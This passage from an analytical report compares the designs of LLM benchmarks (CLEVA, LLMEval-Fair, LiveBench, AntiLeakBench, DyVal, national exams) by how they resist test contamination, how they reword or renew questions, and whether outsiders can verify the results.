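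The mean win rate is even less suited to comparisons over time, because it depends on the other models in the round. A model that beats 11 of its 22 rivals on every task has a mean win rate of 50 percent. If ten stronger models join the next round, its rate falls to 34 percent, even if it gives the same answers. An operator can also change the model behind an API without changing its name, which is why Li and colleagues give dates for the proprietary models they tested.

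A leaderboard can correct for some of this by running a few open models in every round, on its own machines and with the same weights and settings. These models can't learn from earlier rounds. If they all lose about 4 points, the new questions are probably harder, and the leaderboard can allow for that when it interprets a new model's score.

The same models can help detect leaks. If the platform drew test instances at random, about 1,530 of the 23,800 in the second round would be repeats from the first. If the unchanged open models did equally well on the repeated and new questions, but a proprietary model scored 70 percent on the repeats and 60 percent on the rest, its developer would probably have trained on questions from the first round, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.5 points. A leaderboard that normally avoids reuse could still repeat a few hundred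 questions for this check and leave them out of the ranking.

### Was there a second round?

There appears to be no public record of a CLEVA round after the first. Li and colleagues describe frequent rounds as part of CLEVA's design but report results only for the first. Stanford CRFM's release notes from version 0.2.0 to 0.5.1 mention CLEVA only when its scenarios were added, and they list no CLEVA results. In the C2LEVA paper, Li and colleagues reuse CLEVA's list of task types and promise to keep a new leaderboard up to date, but don't mention a later CLEVA round. A later round may still have taken place on CLEVA's own website.

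According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, so a new version is unlikely to appear there. CLEVA has published only one round, and it takes at least two to find out whether a fresh sample lowers the scores of models that have seen the old one.

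## Private test sets and dynamic benchmarks compared with CLEVA's design

CLEVA combines two older designs: the private held-out set, whose questions the evaluator never publishes, and the dynamic benchmark, which regularly replaces its questions or generates new ones. It tries to keep its questions secret and changes them between rounds. To choose between these designs, a leaderboard builder needs to know who sees the questions, how long they stay unseen, what it costs to replace them, whether scores stay comparable, and whether outsiders can check the test.

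### LLMEval-Fair

The benchmark most similar to CLEVA is LLMEval-Fair, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai has used to test models since 2023. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank of 78,009 Chinese university exam questions, which a language model helped expand to over 220,000. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options becomes four fill-in-the-blank questions. Each model takes at least three runs, each with about 100 questions from each of ten subjects, and GPT-4o marks the answers from 0 to 3.

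The operator of a model therefore receives about 3,000 questions, compared with about 23,800 test instances in CLEVA's first round. Based on Zhang and colleagues' counts for all ten subjects, two independent sets of 1,000 share about 18 questions on average. Roughly another 19 are different versions of the same exam question, and together these make up less than 4 percent of the test. If the platform drew evenly from the whole bank, two sets would share only about 4.5 questions. The overlap is larger because small subjects contribute as many questions as large ones, and the bank has only 1,187 questions in military science, compared with 109,974 in medicine.

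LLMEval, the team behind the platform, says it gives models from the same institution different questions each time. This is hard to sustain in subjects with few questions. At three runs each, the five OpenAI models in the published results would need about 1,500 military science questions, so some questions must have been repeated unless the team changed the mix of subjects.

By December 2025 the team had tested nearly 60 models. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored highest, with 93.67 out of 100, and most of the leading models scored close to 90. When the team drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, the models' ranking didn't change. This is encouraging for CLEVA, which also relies on rankings staying the same when the sample changes.

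To allow for easier and harder samples, Zhang and colleagues also report relative scores, defined as a model's score divided by the top model's score on the same questions. In their results, however, they always divide by 93.67, which rescales the scores without correcting for differences in difficulty. Correcting for them would require the top model to answer every sample too.

The evidence that the private questions resisted contamination is mixed. The team removed parts of 1,000 questions and gave six models three attempts to fill each gap. Five models filled more gaps in C-Eval than in the private bank. DeepSeek-V3, for example, filled 136 in C-Eval and 80 in the private bank. OpenAI's o3-mini filled fewer in C-Eval, 45 against 75. Zhang and colleagues also argue that C-Eval overrates contaminated models, because it ranks Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro two places higher than LLMEval-Fair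 does, and they say these two filled the most gaps. But their own table shows that DeepSeek-V3 filled more gaps than Doubao, and C-Eval ranks DeepSeek-V3 two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does.

Zhang and colleagues have now published the entire, previously private question bank, and LLMEval's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face lists about 229,000 rows. Outsiders can now check the questions behind the old scores, but developers can also train on them, so the platform will need new questions for future models.

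### The case against private tests

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tests make independent verification harder. Without access to the questions, outsiders cannot find wrong reference answers or notice that the evaluator has favoured a developer. An evaluator can partly address this by letting auditors see the questions or by publishing them once they are out of use, as LLMEval did. But publication only lets readers check past scores, and they have to trust the auditors for current ones.

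New private questions can also be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 expert-written questions of GPQA cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. Replacing the 23,800 test instances of one CLEVA round at that price would cost about $6.4 million, though most of CLEVA's questions are much easier to write. LLMEval saved money by collecting existing exam questions and having graduate students check them, but students who took those exams may have posted the questions online.

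LLMEval sends questions one at a time, without their answers, and limits how many each participant can request. This stops participants from downloading the question bank, but API operators can still store the questions they receive.

Questions can also leak through the judge model. GPT-4o runs on servers outside the evaluators' control, and they have to send it the questions so it can mark the answers. Zhang and colleagues report over 180,000 evaluation data points. If these are marked answers from 180 independent samples, GPT-4o has received about 88,000 different questions, or roughly 40 percent of the bank. Evaluators can avoid this by running an open model on their own machines as the judge, but they can't run the tested models there unless the developers share the weights.

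A small private set can be useful even if the main test is public. GSM1k is a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues describe it as similar in style, difficulty and human success rate, and Al-Lawati and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 13 percent on it for models such as Mistral. CLEVA could add small private counterparts of its reused datasets, which would require far fewer new questions than replacing those datasets.

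### Tests built from recent material

LiveBench takes its material from sources such as recent maths competitions, news articles, research abstracts and film synopses. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Software can check every answer, so LiveBench doesn't need a judge model, but it can't measure qualities such as how well a story is written. The benchmark had grown to 21 datasets in seven categories when *Position* (2026) analysed its results for 58 models.

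Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and White and colleagues publish the new ones a month later. The other five sixths are public. A model that had memorised all the public questions and could answer 60 percent of the unpublished ones would score about 93 percent overall. The gap between those two scores would be a useful warning of memorisation, although some gap is normal because the updates tend to replace the easiest tasks.

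Some of the test's questions come from maths competitions that can be up to 11 months old when the questions are added, so a recent model may have trained on them. White and colleagues reword the questions and reorder the answer options, which gives limited protection.

To keep the ranking comparable, the team tests the 40 to 50 models on its leaderboard with about 200 questions a month. This works as long as the operators still offer the old models. It also takes steady work, and updates to benchmarks of this kind can stop. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) names two others, RealTimeQA and KoLA, that had barely been updated.

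Like the C2LEVA team, Wu and colleagues warn that new data can include material a model has already seen, so their benchmark, AntiLeakBench, uses facts that changed after a model's training data ended. The software searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates, for changes such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It finds a Wikipedia article that mentions the new fact, then fills in a template to produce a question such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" The model gets the article along with the question. Harder versions add irrelevant articles or ask for a second step, such as naming the team's coach.

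Wu and colleagues' method tests whether a model can find and connect information in a text, even when it remembers an outdated answer. Llama-2-7B gave the exact answer to 40.6 percent of the one-step questions when it received only the right article, and to 9.4 percent when it also received seven irrelevant ones. The method can work in Chinese and needs no human labour, but the researchers limit it to question answering because they can't reliably identify all the knowledge that a summary or a program requires.

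AntiLeakBench also depends on accurate dates. A newspaper may report a transfer weeks before the player officially joins the team, and a developer may misstate when its training data ends. As newer models train on newer text, the benchmark needs newer facts.

A new national exam gives a stronger guarantee against contamination, but only for a short time. The setters of South Korea's university entrance exam, held on 13 November 2025, had spent about 40 days in isolation. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, typed up all 46 maths questions and began testing 24 models within two hours of the exam's release. The models already existed, so they could not have been trained on the questions.

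GPT-5 models got full marks with some combinations of language and input format, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 out of 100. An exam is little use for ranking leading models if they can get full or nearly full marks, and the next one is a year away. Models may also have been trained on many past papers. A Chinese leaderboard could similarly use the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, as an occasional check on its main ranking.

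### Questions generated by rule

DyVal, a system from 2024, generates reasoning problems instead of collecting them. Cheng and colleagues explain that it builds each problem as a directed acyclic graph, a network of steps in which no step depends on its own result. In an arithmetic problem, for example, the first steps could supply numbers and each later step could add or multiply earlier results. The software works out the answer and describes the graph in words. The evaluator can make a problem harder by adding steps.

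A generator can produce a practically unlimited supply of problems. A problem with eight two-digit numbers and seven operations, each of three possible kinds, has about 9 × 10¹⁸ versions. Scores stay comparable if the settings stay the same, and anyone can inspect the generator. But this method only works for abilities that follow exact rules, such as arithmetic and logic. It can't produce a good question about a Chinese idiom or the meaning of a poem. And as with CLEVA's scripted puzzles, developers can train their models on problems from the same generator.

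### What rewording does to a leaked question

Rewording questions takes less work than writing new ones, and Cheng and colleagues say that CLEVA's rewording and sampling together significantly reduce the risk of contamination. Sun and colleagues tested how well this kind of method works by training ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on the original questions from five benchmarks and trying 20 ways of changing those questions.

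Researchers measured the fidelity and resistance of methods for rewording test questions. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording. Resistance is the share of reworded questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original test. A good method needs high values for both, because it should remove the effect of memorisation without turning the test into a different one.

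The table shows results for MMLU after three passes of training on its questions.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| MPA, a combination of six changes | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions about the same basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.965 |

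Synonyms and typing errors barely helped. Larger changes helped more but also changed what the test measured. In one case, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. None of the 16 methods meant to keep a question's meaning gave significantly better resistance on all five benchmarks.

Translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959 on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places. On the other four benchmarks, resistance rose by at most 0.013. This adds to the doubts about CLEVA's translated tasks, since most of them don't involve invented facts.

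Sun and colleagues used Min-K% and two other detection methods to choose clean models. Min-K% is unreliable, so some of the models may already have seen the older benchmarks. This can't explain the results for RepliQA, which came out in December 2024, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Synonyms did raise resistance somewhat on RepliQA, from 0.597 to 0.688.

CLEVA's synonym swaps and character errors closely resemble the changes that did little to counter contamination on MMLU, so a model that has seen a public question will probably still recognise CLEVA's altered copy. Sun and colleagues didn't test conversion to traditional characters or Cantonese, but a model that recognises a question in simplified characters may well recognise it in traditional ones.

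Another approach leaves the questions unchanged and alters how the model answers. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare each answer, as the model generates it, with the answer it would give by always choosing the most likely token. When the two start to match, their method lowers the probability of the next matching token to that of the second most likely token. This makes the model less likely to reproduce a memorised solution, but evaluators need control over its token probabilities, which a normal API doesn't provide.

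### Which kinds of contamination remain

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly and distinguishes five kinds according to which precautions fail to stop them. The last column of the table applies these categories to the designs above.

| Kind | How the model gets an advantage | Where it remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It trained on the test question | CLEVA's reused datasets, LLMEval-Fair since its release, LiveBench's public questions |
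| Derivative | It trained on the source of the question | CLEVA, LLMEval-Fair |
| Temporal | It trained on data from after the answer became known | LiveBench and AntiLeakBench, if the model is newer than the material |
| Distributional | It trained on many questions with the same pattern | All of them, especially DyVal and national exams |
| Acquired | It finds the answer during the test | Any test where the model can search the web or the test files |

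Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set stops only direct contamination. A private medical question, for example, may come from a published case report that the model has read. Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. Reading textbooks is a legitimate way to learn facts, but a model that remembers the case report hasn't shown that it can make the diagnosis.

Acquired contamination is a particular problem when CLEVA tests models through an API. Angulo and colleagues recommend cutting the model off from the internet and reading the record of its actions. CLEVA can do neither when the model runs on its operator's server, because CLEVA receives only the response. In LLMEval-Fair, web search raised GPT-4o's score from 82.51 to 83.74, but the increase doesn't show whether the model found useful background or the exam question itself.

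For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues suggest changing names and numbers, or generating new versions of the questions, and reporting how much the score changes. This can reveal that a model has memorised particular examples, but not that it was trained on questions from the same generator, because the new versions follow the same pattern.

The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders used them to assess 41 documents about models and evaluations, and their median agreement score was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination.

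### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to avoid both keeping tests secret and constantly renewing them. They object to dynamic tests because these take a lot of effort and make progress hard to track. They propose publishing a test in a form that a model can answer but not learn from.

When a language model reads a question, each layer stores numbers called keys and values for every token. To write an answer, the model needs these numbers and one more set for the last token, but it doesn't need the text again. Normal training does need the text, so Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the stored numbers and the reference answers without the questions. The numbers would come from a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would convert them for each other model.

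However, the stored numbers don't hide the text very well. In a standard model of this type, the first layer's values depend only on the token. Anyone with the anchor model's weights could calculate these values for its whole vocabulary and match them to the stored numbers to recover the question token by token. It might be even easier to load the numbers into the model and ask it to repeat the question. A developer could also train on the reference answers while using the stored numbers as fixed input.

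Conversion is another weak point. Al-Lawati and colleagues base it partly on Cross-LoRA, a method designed to transfer small add-ons between models, not the exact content of a question. If the conversion loses a number or a negation, the model will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and models similar to the anchor will have an advantage. The proposal also requires access to a model's internals, so CLEVA couldn't use it for closed models, whose APIs accept text but not stored keys and values.

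### The designs side by side

The row for LLMEval-Fair describes it as it worked before its release.

| Design | Who sees the questions | How long they stay unseen | Cost of renewal | Comparable scores | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVA | API operators; anyone, for the released part | Until first use; reused data was already public | High: about 23,800 new test instances per round | Within a round | Partial |
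| LLMEval-Fair | API operators and the judge's host | Until first use, if not already online | Medium: collecting and checking exams | Roughly, across samples | Little |
| LiveBench | API operators, then everyone | About a month after being added | Medium: steady monthly work | Within an update | Yes, after a month |
| AntiLeakBench | Everyone, once published | Until models train on newer data | Low: automatic | On the same set of facts | Yes |
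| DyVal | Everyone can see the generator | New questions for every test | Very low | Yes, with the same settings | Yes |
| Exam on release day | Everyone, after the exam | Until models train on newer data | Low, but only once a year | Within one exam | Yes |
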